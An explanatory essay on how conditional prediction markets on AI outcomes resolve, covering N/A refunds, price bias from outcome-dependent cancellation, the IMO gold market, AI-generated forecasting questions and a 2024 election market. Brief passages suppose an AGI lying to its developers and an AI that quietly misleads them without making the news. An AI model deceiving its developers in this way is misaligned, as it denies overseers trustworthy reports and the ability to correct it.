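# Resolution criteria for conditional prediction markets on AI outcomes, and why some markets resolve N/A

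## How a conditional market pays out and what N/A does

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. The price of a share is an estimate of how likely the event is, and it moves as traders learn things or change their minds. In a conditional prediction market, bets on an outcome count only if another event, the condition, occurs. If it does not, everyone gets their stake back. The forecasting site Manifold calls this cancellation N/A, for "not applicable".

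Conditional markets appeal to people interested in artificial intelligence because much of what they want to know is hypothetical, such as how things will turn out if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) arrives before 2035. An ordinary market on "AGI arrives and things turn out well" combines two uncertainties, while a conditional market isolates the second. But the price is meaningful only if traders know which facts will settle the bet. The rules that specify those facts are the resolution criteria, and the person, panel or program that applies them is the resolver. The criteria are hard to write for AI outcomes, and although N/A looks like the most harmless option, much of the difficulty involves it.

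### Shares, prices and resolvers

A YES share pays 1 unit of currency if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A NO share does the reverse. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) writes these payoffs as X and 1 − X, where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. One share of each therefore always pays a total of 1. Polymarket, a betting exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, builds this into its contracts by letting holders redeem a YES and a NO together for one USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) notes that the two prices therefore sum to one in equilibrium.

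Manifold's *FAQ* gives the standard argument for reading the price as a probability. Suppose YES costs 0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. Each share is worth 0.60 to her on average, so she buys, expecting to make 0.10 per share. Her buying pushes the price up. If she pushes it too high, someone else can make money by pushing it back down. The price settles when nobody with money to spare sees a profit in moving it.

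Long before the web, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked with the price of a bet divided by its stake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the betting quotient. If someone's betting quotients break the axioms of probability, an opponent can construct a set of bets that guarantees that person a loss. This is a reason for prices to follow the axioms, but it doesn't make them accurate. *Semantic Non-Fungibility* reads prices as probabilities under "standard assumptions", which are roughly that traders have enough money, pay no fees, and don't mind risk or waiting. Markets on AI especially strain the assumption about waiting, since some may stay open for decades.

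Manifold uses play money called mana (Ṁ). New users get Ṁ1,000 free and cannot turn it into cash. Anyone can open a market, and the creator normally resolves it, using their own judgment where the criteria call for it. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Manifold considers the creator's use of judgment an advantage because it allows markets on questions such as whether the creator will enjoy the metaverse.

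The other relevant site, Metaculus, is not strictly a market, because its users enter probabilities instead of buying shares. The site combines these into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It scores users for accuracy and pays cash only in prize tournaments. Metaculus staff resolve the questions. *Question writing*, the site's rules for question writers, bars them from reserving that power for themselves and rules out most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. For a few questions of unusually high importance, Metaculus names a "Resolution Council" of one or more people whose verdict is final.

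### The price of a conditional share

Call the condition C and the outcome Y. A trader buys one YES share at price x, and three things can happen:

- C fails. She gets x back and has gained nothing.
- C holds and Y happens. She receives 1 and has gained 1 − x.
- C holds and Y does not happen. She has lost x.

Weight each result by its probability, writing P(Y | C) for the chance of Y given C, and her expected profit is

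P(C) × [P(Y | C) × (1 − x) − (1 − P(Y | C)) × x] = P(C) × [P(Y | C) − x].

The expected profit from buying YES at price x is zero when x = P(Y | C). Traders can expect to profit by buying YES below that price or NO above it, so the price should settle at the conditional probability.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company announces AGI before 2035 (C) and, if it does, a 25% chance that its government takes control of it within a year (Y). YES is trading at Ṁ0.20, and a trader buys 100 shares for Ṁ20. There is a 60% chance of no announcement, in which case she gets her Ṁ20 back. If there is an announcement, she has a 25% chance of gaining Ṁ80 and a 75% chance of losing Ṁ20, for an average gain of Ṁ5. Her expected profit is therefore 0.4 × Ṁ5 = Ṁ2. If she had paid Ṁ0.25 a share, her expected profit would have been zero.

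Splitting the bet into two parts gives the same price. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) defines the conditional trade as above and points out that it equals a bundle of two simpler securities. One pays $1 if the condition and outcome both occur, and the other pays back the price if the condition fails. In the example, the first is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = $0.10 and the second 0.6 × 0.25 = $0.15, for a total of $0.25.

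The first of those securities, sold alone, is a joint market, which is an ordinary market on whether the condition and the outcome both happen. If the condition fails, it resolves NO instead of refunding traders. Its fair price is 0.10. Dividing that by 0.40, the price of an ordinary market on the condition, gives the same conditional probability as before, 0.25, and no trades need to be cancelled.

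So a question whose criteria don't cover a failed condition has two possible prices, and traders can disagree about which one they are paying. In the comments on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, two people argued over a market on whether the horse Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby. Forte dropped out on the morning of the race. One commenter took the question to mean "will Forte win, if he runs?" and wanted the essay to list this among the proper uses of N/A. The other thought it was a clear NO. Both readings are sensible, and bookmakers sell both kinds of bet. They usually offer shorter odds on the kind that is refunded if the horse doesn't run, as expected from the arithmetic.

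In the profit formula, P(C) sits outside the brackets, so it affects how much a trader can expect to earn by correcting a wrong price (very little, if the condition is unlikely) but not the price itself. A conditional market at 25% looks the same whether the condition is nearly certain or nearly impossible. To make this probability visible, some Manifold users proposed adding "N/A shares" to every market, a third kind of share that pays out if the market resolves N/A. In the proposal's worked example, Ṁ100 buys about 274 YES shares with no refund, or about 190 YES shares plus 100 N/A shares that return the stake if the market is cancelled. The price of N/A shares would then give the chance of cancellation. Manifold traders put the chance of the site trying the scheme by the end of 2025 at 5%.

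Metaculus also elicits P(Y | C), but without a price. Its "conditional pair" takes two existing questions, a parent and a child, and collects one forecast of the child in case the parent resolves Yes and another in case it resolves No. In the FAQ's example, the parent is whether it rains today and the child is whether it rains tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus doesn't score the "if No" forecast. If tomorrow is then dry, the "if Yes" forecast resolves No and is scored like any other. The site aims for "proper" scoring, under which a forecaster does best by giving her true probability. Since a forecast counts only when its condition holds, she does best by giving her true probability for those cases, which is P(Y | C).

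### What a cancellation undoes

When a market resolves N/A, Manifold reverses sales as well as purchases. Traders who bought shares and held them get their money back, but those who sold at a profit lose that profit. Suppose a trader buys 100 YES shares at Ṁ0.20 and sells them at Ṁ0.60, turning Ṁ20 into Ṁ60. If the market later resolves N/A, Manifold takes back the Ṁ40 profit, and if she has since lost it elsewhere, her balance can go below zero. The people who put up mana to get trading started also get it back.

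Reversing every trade when a conditional market resolves N/A is harsh, but it at least ensures that traders gain or lose only if the condition is met. If early sellers could keep their gains, traders could profit from price swings even when the condition was never met, and the price would start to depend on those cases.

An N/A refund doesn't fully protect people who trade in several markets at once. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* raises this problem. Suppose a trader buys YES at 0.40 in one market and NO at 0.50 in another on nearly the same question, paying 0.90 for a pair that should return 1 either way. If the second market resolves N/A, she gets her 0.50 back but is left with an unhedged bet on YES that she never wanted. Even a trader with a single position loses the use of her mana while the market is open.

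### N/A by rule and N/A by decision

There are two quite different routes to an N/A, and arguments about whether N/A is "fair" often run them together.

One kind of N/A resolution happens by rule: the criteria say in advance that a certain event will cancel the market, and the event happens. Every conditional market relies on such a rule. Daniel Reeves, who wrote the Manifold essay on N/A, gives the example of a market on whether Biden would beat Trump that resolves N/A if either dies before the election. Traders know the terms when they buy, and Reeves lists such cases as an exception to his general advice to avoid N/A wherever possible.

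The other kind is N/A by decision, which nobody planned. Something happened that the criteria didn't cover, or two readings of them turned out to be equally defensible, and the resolver chose N/A because any other answer looked worse. Reeves accepts this too in some cases, such as when a creator changes the criteria after people have bet and every possible resolution would cheat somebody. But he is much warier of it, and treats lobbying by traders for an N/A as a reason to refuse it.

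Manifold once let creators resolve their own markets N/A, according to its earlier *Market details* page. The current FAQ limits that power to moderators and staff, and warns creators not to open markets expecting to be able to use it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to run a conditional market there, because such a market needs N/A to work.

According to its current FAQ, Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when reality is unclear, for example because reports conflict or the expected data source has stopped reporting. It resolves a question as "annulled" when reality is clear but the question is not, because the criteria left out the case that occurred or relied on an assumption that failed. It also annuls any conditional forecast whose condition was not met. Neither ambiguous nor annulled questions are scored. Until April 2023, Metaculus labeled all of these cases "ambiguous",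 so older questions don't show the difference.

On Metaculus, "annulled" covers both an N/A by rule, when the condition failed, and an N/A by decision, when the author wrote a bad question. Anyone counting annulled AI questions to find out how often the criteria went wrong would need to remove the first group by hand. "Ambiguous" is usually an N/A by decision, although an author can write it into the criteria, for example as the result if a named source shuts down.

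### When the chance of N/A depends on the answer

The price of a conditional share correctly ignores the worlds in which the condition fails, so N/A seems neutral when only a failed condition can trigger it. N/A becomes a problem when something else can also cancel the market and is more likely under one answer than under the other.

Take the condition as met, and let p be the chance that the true answer is YES. Let v1 be the chance of an N/A if the answer is YES, and v0 the chance of an N/A if it is NO. A YES share bought at x gains 1 − x only when the answer is YES and the market survives, which has probability p(1 − v1). It loses x when the answer is NO and the market survives, with probability (1 − p)(1 − v0). Set the expected gain equal to the expected loss,

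p(1 − v1)(1 − x) = (1 − p)(1 − v0)x,

and solve for the price:

x = p(1 − v1) / [p(1 − v1) + (1 − p)(1 − v0)].

Traders who know how the resolver behaves will pay the probability of YES given that the market does not end in N/A, rather than p.

N/A resolutions could distort the price of a market on whether the first AGI, if there is one, will be honest with its developers. One proven lie is enough to resolve the market NO, but resolving it YES requires showing that there were no lies, so a careful resolver may well give up and choose N/A. Suppose the true chance of honesty is 30%, and the resolver chooses N/A half the time when the system is honest and never when it is not. The price would then be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 0.18, even if every trader believed the chance of honesty was 30%.

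With p fixed at 0.30, other patterns of N/A give other prices:

| Chance of N/A if YES (v1) | Chance of N/A if NO (v0) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the second row, half of all such markets end in N/A and the price is still right. Frequent cancellation wastes people's work, but it does not by itself bias the price. The price stays unbiased only if N/A is equally likely under every answer. Reeves reached the same principle in the comments under his essay, where he suggested that the chance of an N/A should be "consistent across all universes" that the market is predicting among.

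People do write questions like the one in the last row. Reeves imagines a creator who opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. If they come, he wins. If they don't, he says that "aliens" was never defined, raises concerns about fairness, and resolves the market N/A. Since he can't lose, he should be willing to pay almost any price below 1. Metaculus warns that this can also happen innocently, when a question has no clear way to resolve No and so can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. Forecasters who notice have an incentive to answer 100%, whatever they believe. Traders can also set up a one-sided bet. One commenter on the essay described bettors who notice an ambiguity, keep quiet about it, back the side that pays more, and plan to demand an N/A if the creator rules against them.

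N/A by rule can distort a market's price, just as N/A by decision can, even when the rule is public and clear. In Reeves's best example, someone considering a virtual-reality headset opens a market on whether they would be glad they bought it, and promises to resolve it N/A if the price persuades them not to buy. If the headset is bad, traders will probably find out, the price will fall, and the person won't buy, so those who bet NO will get a refund instead of a win. But they lose their full stake if the person buys the headset and is glad. Traders are therefore reluctant to bet NO, and the price stays too high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person would be glad, and the market resolves N/A in 90% of the cases where they wouldn't be and 20% of the cases where they would. The formula then gives a price of 0.47.

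The figure of 0.47 is correct as the probability that the buyer will be glad, given that the market didn't put them off. In every conditional market, a condition that bears on the outcome makes N/A more likely under one answer than the other, which moves the price away from the unconditional probability. The asker wanted that shift, and it is a bias only if people read the price as the answer to a different question. Whether even a perfect conditional probability reveals what an action would cause is a further problem. Someone writing criteria can list every route to N/A apart from the stated condition and check whether each is more likely when the answer is YES or when it is NO.

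When one answer is easier to prove than the other, the resolver can often avoid N/A by resolving to a probability. If an event mostly happened, for example, the creator can resolve the market to 75%, and each YES share pays 0.75. Reeves would do something similar when a market depends on the private judgment of a creator who has disappeared. He argues that not knowing the answer is different from the question not applying, and he would pay out at a fair estimate of the chance that the creator would have said YES. In the honesty example, a resolver who could not find a lie but could not rule one out might pay 0.80 a share, and people who had backed honesty would get most of their winnings instead of a refund.

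One source for the fraction is the market's own price. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this his default for ambiguous markets that he can settle no other way, including some conditional markets whose condition never occurred. But traders are then paid according to where the price ends up, which gives them a reason to manipulate it. Reeves points out that in the headset market, someone rich enough to hold the price at 1% ensures that the purchase never happens and then collects when the market resolves at 1%. Reeves guesses that few would dare, because the buyer might buy the headset anyway and like it. To guard against manipulation, Mowshowitz excludes its effect from the price and uses the result only if he finds it a reasonable estimate, so traders in his markets are still betting partly on his judgment.

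## Writing a vague condition: "we get left behind"

Being left behind is a common worry in arguments about AI. Someone who wanted to predict its effects might open a market such as the hypothetical "If we get left behind, will US unemployment go above 10% before 2040?" The outcome is clear enough, because the US government publishes an unemployment rate every month. But the condition, which determines whether anyone's bet counts, is vague.

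"We" could mean Americans, the democracies, office workers or the human race. The condition doesn't specify who gets ahead, or whether they lead in test scores, chips, weapons or income. It has no date, so a rival's three-week lead in 2029 might or might not count. The order of events is also unspecified, so if unemployment spikes in 2028 and "we" fall behind in 2031, it is unclear whether the spike counts. The condition also has no named judge to settle these questions.

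A vague outcome can lead a resolver to pay the wrong side. A vague condition also lets the resolver choose whether to pay anyone at all, probably after the outcome is known. If unemployment had passed 10%, most people would agree that somebody had been left behind. If it had stayed at 4%, they would be inclined to say nobody had, and the resolver would refund everyone. This outcome-dependent N/A would push the price too high, as in the headset market.

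### Three readings

On the most political reading, a country slows its AI development and a rival overtakes it. A version anyone could check might require that Congress pass a law before 2029 limiting the training of large AI models, and that a developer headquartered in China hold the top score on a named public benchmark on 31 December 2030. But the benchmark covers only publicly tested models, so it would miss a secret military system. It would also miss a lead in chips or in how widely businesses use AI. Checking on a single date could count a lead that lasts only a week. The criterion also checks only that both events happened, not whether the country fell behind because it slowed down, which was the original worry.

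"We" could also mean humanity, which survives while AIs outgrow it or leave without it. A market could ask whether the International Energy Agency reports, for some year before 2040, that computing used more than half of the world's electricity, with at least a billion people still alive. This condition loses nearly everything of interest. It could be met even if humans owned all of those computers and were happy with them. It would also miss AIs that literally left Earth, since computing elsewhere in the solar system would use none of the world's electricity.

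People also disagree about whether this outcome would be bad, and no electricity statistic will settle that disagreement. The LessWrong post *Manifold If okay AGI, why* defines an "okay" future as one that achieves at least 20% of the value it could have had. A commenter asked why 20% should be okay and 0.00002% not. The commenter expected that life would feel great even if AIs "pensioned us off" with a tiny share and took the rest of the galaxy.

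On the third, economic reading, AI makes the world richer but some workers or countries miss the gains. For American workers, the criterion could be that inflation-adjusted median earnings of full-time workers whose education ended with high school are lower in 2035 than in 2025, while output per person is at least 25% higher. This is the easiest of the three to measure, though it can't separate the effects of AI from those of trade or ageing. It also leaves out people who lost their jobs, so the median could rise if the lowest-paid lost theirs first. Countries that missed the gains would need a different criterion.

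Each of these criteria relies on somebody else's numbers, and a single source can fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a 2026 blog post on prediction markets, describes a Polymarket question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. That question relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before resolution, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved the market YES, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member.

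### What the vague price would mean

If the creator doesn't pick a reading, traders have to guess which one the resolver will apply. For each reading, let w be the chance that the resolver applies it, c the chance that the condition holds on that reading, and y the chance of high unemployment if it does. The expected profit on a YES share bought at price x is the sum, over the readings, of w × c × (y − x). Setting this to zero gives

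x = (sum of w × c × y) / (sum of w × c).

Here are some invented numbers:

| Reading | Chance the resolver applies it (w) | Chance the condition holds (c) | Chance of the outcome if it holds (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival country overtakes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| AIs outgrow humans | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Workers miss the gains | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

Traders get a refund when the condition fails, so readings on which it will probably fail count for less in the price. With the figures in the table, the price is 0.086 / 0.40, or about 0.22, which mixes the three readings and doesn't estimate the probability on any one of them. If the condition were equally likely on every reading, the price would be the average weighted by w: 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.26.

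Now suppose the creator posts a comment about competition with China, and traders decide that the rival-country reading has an 80% chance and the others 10% each. The price drops to about 0.14, even though nothing has happened to AI or the job market. This calculation understates the problem, because it assumes that the resolver picks a reading without looking at what happened.

### How much ambiguity is tolerable?

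*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* illustrates this complaint with Polymarket's market on the Venezuelan presidential election of July 2024. The criteria made "official information from Venezuela" the primary source but added that a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. Nicolás Maduro's government announced that he had won, and the opposition published more credible figures showing that he had lost to its candidate, Edmundo González. The market stayed in dispute for days. At one point Maduro's price fell to 63%, probably because the US government had said it thought González had won. The market resolved to González, with $6.15 million bet.

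The post's author would have chosen Maduro because of the word "primary". A Metaculus question with similar wording resolved to Maduro. A Manifold market had asked whom the national electoral council would declare the winner, so the answer was clear even to people who thought the council was lying.

One commenter didn't think disputed resolutions were a huge problem, because most markets resolve clearly and traders can allow for disputes if they affect 5% of markets. Ambiguity is about as likely to help a trader as to hurt her, so its effects mostly cancel out for someone with positions in 10,000 markets, though the gap between buying and selling prices widens somewhat. Another commenter thought 5% was far too high for Polymarket, which had over 1,000 markets and perhaps 3 to 10 ambiguous resolutions a year.

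The author replied with the example of a security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on the head of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Traders could price it, but if the price fell by 10%, nobody could tell whether Google was in trouble or Pichai was losing hair. The author also expected disputes to be most common over controversial events, where people most need a source they can trust.

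Diversification helps traders, but it doesn't help a reader who wants one conditional probability, because the errors in 9,999 other markets don't cancel the error in that one. The 5% figure may also be far too low for AI. One commenter guessed that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift their own forecast by more than 10%. These are only guesses, but the example is convincing: most questions about AI benchmarks don't say whether a model may search the web, or whether it may answer many times and submit its most common answer. The commenter thought the rate would be easy to halve but hard to get down to 5%.

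### The letter and the spirit

The obvious remedy is to write longer rules, but long rules can drift away from the question in the headline. The exchange Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, ran a real-money market called "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" Its rules carefully defined what counted as broad debt relief. They also required the relief to come through a law or an executive order. In 2022 the Biden administration announced broad relief by neither route, and people who had correctly predicted the policy lost money. (The Supreme Court struck the plan down the following year, so even the plain-English answer was less certain than it looked.)

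In an older case, the exchange Tradesports ran a market on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched missiles, but the department declined to comment on whether they had left the country's airspace, so the market resolved NO. The exchange's spokesman said traders were obliged to know the rules before they bet.

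Astral Codex Ten gives more recent examples. Kalshi's market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars was to resolve once a major news source published the figures. The *New York Times* published one number minutes after the show and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first number. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of" the country. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured Maduro, and the US government announced that it would run the country, a claim it later walked back. The market resolved NO. Astral Codex Ten treats both cases as honest disputes over ambiguous rules, and doubts that anyone can specify every possible state of the world in advance.

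A common rule is that a resolver should use the author's intent when a question's wording is ambiguous and ignore it when the wording is clear. This rule is hard to apply because forecasters disagree about which wordings are clear. A phrase may seem obvious to the author and a few like-minded friends but not to hundreds of strangers with money at stake.

The choice also affects how people write questions. "Will Democrats pass H.R. 2280 with 51 votes in the Senate?" is precise, but it resolves NO if the same gun restrictions pass as part of another bill. "Will a bill such as H.R. 2280 become law?" is closer to what the asker cares about, but someone has to decide which bills are similar enough. The rival-country criterion above has the same weakness as the first question. If the leading Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore, the United States would not count as left behind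 under a literal reading.

A market's creator can make a vague condition clearer by stating its purpose in a sentence, then how it will be measured, then which takes precedence if the two conflict. For the invented market, the creator could say that the purpose is to learn what happens if American AI policy lets China take the lead, that the benchmark is the test, and that the resolver may overrule the benchmark if the leading developer has only changed its address. Traders can then ask the resolver about hypothetical cases in the comments before they bet. They still depend on the resolver's judgment, but they know who the resolver is and roughly how much discretion the resolver has.

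### The Olympiad market

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is one of the best-documented AI markets whose criteria have been tested by events. About 2,900 people traded on it. The Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students six hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. The market grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

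The two men had made slightly different predictions. Both started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems that required developers to release their system as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his prediction in terms of whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano kept the requirement that the AI be built before the Olympiad. The market's description quoted both statements but dropped the open-source rule, and the market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

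Even with named judges, traders had to guess how the judges would decide. One trader on Manifold pointed out that solutions to the problems appear online almost immediately, so any model released in December 2025 would have seen them. A company might claim to have filtered them out of its training data, and the two judges would have to decide whether to believe it. The same trader thought the market was biased toward YES because either judge's approval was enough. This is correct, since if each judge had an independent 20% chance of wrongly accepting a doubtful result, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 36%.

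Other traders asked what would happen if nobody knew how long the system had run, or if neither judge said anything. The creator replied on Manifold that he would be very surprised if neither man commented on a convincing result. If the two disagreed, he would give them time to confer, but an acknowledgment from either one would still be enough for YES. Yudkowsky also replied on Manifold, saying that he and Christiano would probably work out how their debate had been settled and write it up.

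When traders wondered whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, Christiano ruled on Manifold that only the 2025 Olympiad now counted. He later posted a long list of rulings, though he doubted that most of the situations they covered would come up. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language and generate many candidates, but had to choose one to submit. There would be no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. If a company would not say how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume the system had exceeded the time limit. If the grading was truly uncertain, he would resolve the market to his own probability that the answers deserved gold.

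A competing market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, put more of this in its rules from the start. It counted a result only if reliable publications reported it within a month of the contest, which left less time for the solutions to leak into training data. It also set human time limits and banned internet access. Traders noticed that prices on the Olympiad markets had diverged, and asked the creator of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market to clarify his rules.

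In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the IMO's president confirmed Google's score. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers, and OpenAI said that it had kept to the human time limits without tools or internet. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results are hard to compare when teams choose their own test conditions. Under Christiano's post, one commenter thought that OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the standard of the bet, although the market had jumped to 93%. According to a later comment, the market resolved YES, with Christiano confirming.

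The market worked partly because both judges knew what the question was for, and because the one who confirmed the result had forecast that it was unlikely. It was also lucky that the two announcements came soon after the contest and that one had official grading, so most of the hard cases never arose.

The open-source clause could have changed the answer. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists trades in a market with a nearly identical headline and about $1 million in volume. That market's resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics, and it would resolve YES if either showed that an AI had won. YES shares in the listed trades sold for 0.1 cents, probably because neither company had entered either contest.

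Manifold also opened a version of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market as a sweepstakes with real prizes, then resolved it N/A before anyone had traded. According to a reply on Manifold, the criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes, though the same wording was apparently acceptable for play money.

People may learn little even from a market that resolves cleanly. Christiano had written beforehand that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* later argued that the result was weak evidence about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

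### Questions written by machines

Language models could perhaps write the careful rules that people find tedious. Astral Codex Ten calls this the most interesting proposal it has seen, since a model can list pages of edge cases. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, drafted 14,073 questions, and added resolution criteria. Other agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Keeping only the questions with the top rating on all three, then removing duplicates, left 1,499.

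The paper estimates that about 96% of these questions were verifiable and unambiguous. An expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found that 3 should be annulled. The estimate assumes that every annulment rate was equally likely beforehand, which in effect adds one good question and one bad one to the sample. That gives an annulment rate of 4/102, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The paper compares this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, but 8% is inside the interval, so the machine's advantage is uncertain.

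The 95% accuracy figure comes from the same 100 questions. Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each one, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was brought in if they disagreed. The expert found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled. With the same adjustment, these four errors give an error rate of 5/102, or 4.9%.

"Unambiguous" here mostly means that the question did not have to be annulled. All three bad questions failed because data was unavailable, not because anyone disputed what a word meant. Other expert forecasters judged the wording of 149 of the questions directly and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

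Very little of this carries over to questions about AI catastrophe. The questions all had to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and they covered subjects such as drug approvals, bond yields, hurricanes and court filings. None of the twelve topic groups was about AI. Bosse and colleagues list AI development and conditional questions as subjects for later work, although one of their sample questions already begins "If a federal government shutdown occurs". Their filter would also have excluded most "left behind" questions, because it kept only those that an agent was very certain it could resolve.

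The agents had trouble confirming that something had *not* happened unless it would have made the news. An AI takeover would presumably be noticed, but an AI that quietly misled its developers might not be, and a resolver that treated the lack of news as proof would record that the AI had been honest. On their own, the Gemini agents would also have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, so given "if we get left behind", they would probably have picked an interpretation and paid out.

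## The 2024 election winner market: resolving N/A when the criteria fail

A market can fail even when everyone agrees on what its words mean. A Manifold user opened a market on who would win the 2024 US presidential election, with a list of candidates to bet on. In July 2024 President Joe Biden dropped out, and his vice president, Kamala Harris, who was not on the list, became the Democratic candidate.

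According to a commenter under Daniel Reeves's essay on Manifold, the market's creator was inactive and nobody could add Harris as an answer. Manifold lets creators choose between independent answers, which each resolve YES or NO, and linked answers, whose prices sum to 100%. This market had linked answers, so the resolver had to pick one from the list, and none of them would be true if Harris won.

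Cancelling this market might be unavoidable, so the moderators had to decide when to cancel it and then write a title to match. In most disputes about N/A, people instead use the existing title and description to work out whether to cancel. The moderators chose to resolve the market N/A only if Harris won. Somebody else suggested resolving it N/A whoever won, because it had confused hundreds of traders. In that person's view, the question had always been which listed person would win, provided that both major parties' nominees were on the list.

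The gap in the list was easier to foresee than it may seem. According to Fortune (2024), few pundits were willing to suggest before the June debate that Biden would leave the race, but bettors on Polymarket and PredictIt were already treating his exit as a real possibility.

### What the rule does to the price

The moderators had turned the market into a conditional market, with "Harris does not win" as the condition. Suppose Trump has a 50% chance of winning, Harris 49%, and the other listed candidates 1% between them. A trader who buys a Trump share at price x gains 1 − x if Trump wins and loses x if one of the minor candidates wins. If Harris wins, she gets her money back. The fair price satisfies

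0.50 × (1 − x) = 0.01 × x,

so x = 0.50 / 0.51, or about 98%. This is the formula for outcome-dependent N/A in its most extreme form, since N/A is certain if Harris wins and impossible otherwise. A visitor who took the price for a forecast would think that Trump had almost won an election that was really a coin toss.

The price also barely responds to news about the race:

| Trump's chance | Harris's chance | Other candidates | Trump's price |
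|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 1% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 49% | 1% | 98.0% |
| 70% | 29% | 1% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 47% | 3% | 94.3% |

Trump's chances more than double between the first row and the third, but his price rises by less than two points. Giving the minor candidates two more points, as in the last row, lowers his price by almost four. Someone who knew that the minor candidates had exactly a 1% chance could calculate Trump's chances from his price. But a price of 98% would imply a 49% chance and a price of 97% would imply 32%, so ordinary noise in the price would make the estimate unreliable.

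In a comment on Manifold, TheoSpears suggested that traders could open a side market on whether the original market would resolve N/A. Reeves thought this might give people a way to hedge but guessed that it wouldn't help much. It would have helped a lot for the election market, because N/A would happen exactly when Harris won. The side market would have been a market on Harris, priced at 49%, and multiplying the 98% by the remaining 51% gives Trump's real chance of 50%.

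The rule also moved money between people who had already bet. Suppose that in early July one trader paid 0.60 for a Trump share and another paid 0.40 to bet against him. If Harris had been on the list, each position would now be worth 0.50. Under the moderators' rule, the Trump share pays 1 if he wins and returns 0.60 if Harris wins, so it is worth 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.60, or about 0.79. The bet against him is worth only about 0.21, because a Harris victory now refunds the 0.40 instead of paying 1. Cancelling the market whoever won would have refunded both traders in full. The first trader therefore had reason to lobby for the moderators' rule, and the second for adding Harris to the list.

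There is still a reasonable case for what the moderators did. People who bought Trump shares had been promised a payout if he won, and the rule preserved that payout by cancelling the market only if no listed answer was true. The alternatives for a Harris victory were also unappealing. Putting the whole payout on Biden, for example, would have correctly rewarded people who bet against Trump, but also people who bet on a man who wasn't running. Trump won, so the refund clause never applied, but the market had stopped being useful as a forecast in July.

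### Criteria that leave room for surprises

Other questions about the same election show that this was easy to avoid. Metaculus' *Who will be elected US President in 2024?* had a separate yes/no question for each possible candidate, including Harris and several people who never ran, such as Michelle Obama and Gavin Newsom. If someone unlisted had won, every question could have resolved No. Manifold's *What will be the exact electoral college outcome* had linked answers but included an "OTHER" option for unlisted results. A market on which company will first announce AGI needs one of these two designs, because the company may not exist yet.

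A creator can also say in advance how a market will resolve if an expected event doesn't take place. Manifold's *Will Kamala Harris win the debate against Trump?* was to resolve N/A if they never debated. They did debate, and it resolved YES based on polls. On Manifold's *What major events will occur in connection with 2024 election?*, one answer predicted deadly political violence "If Biden (Harris) wins". It resolved N/A, and the matching answer for a Trump victory resolved NO. Someone presumably added the name in brackets after Biden withdrew, which made clear what the condition now meant.

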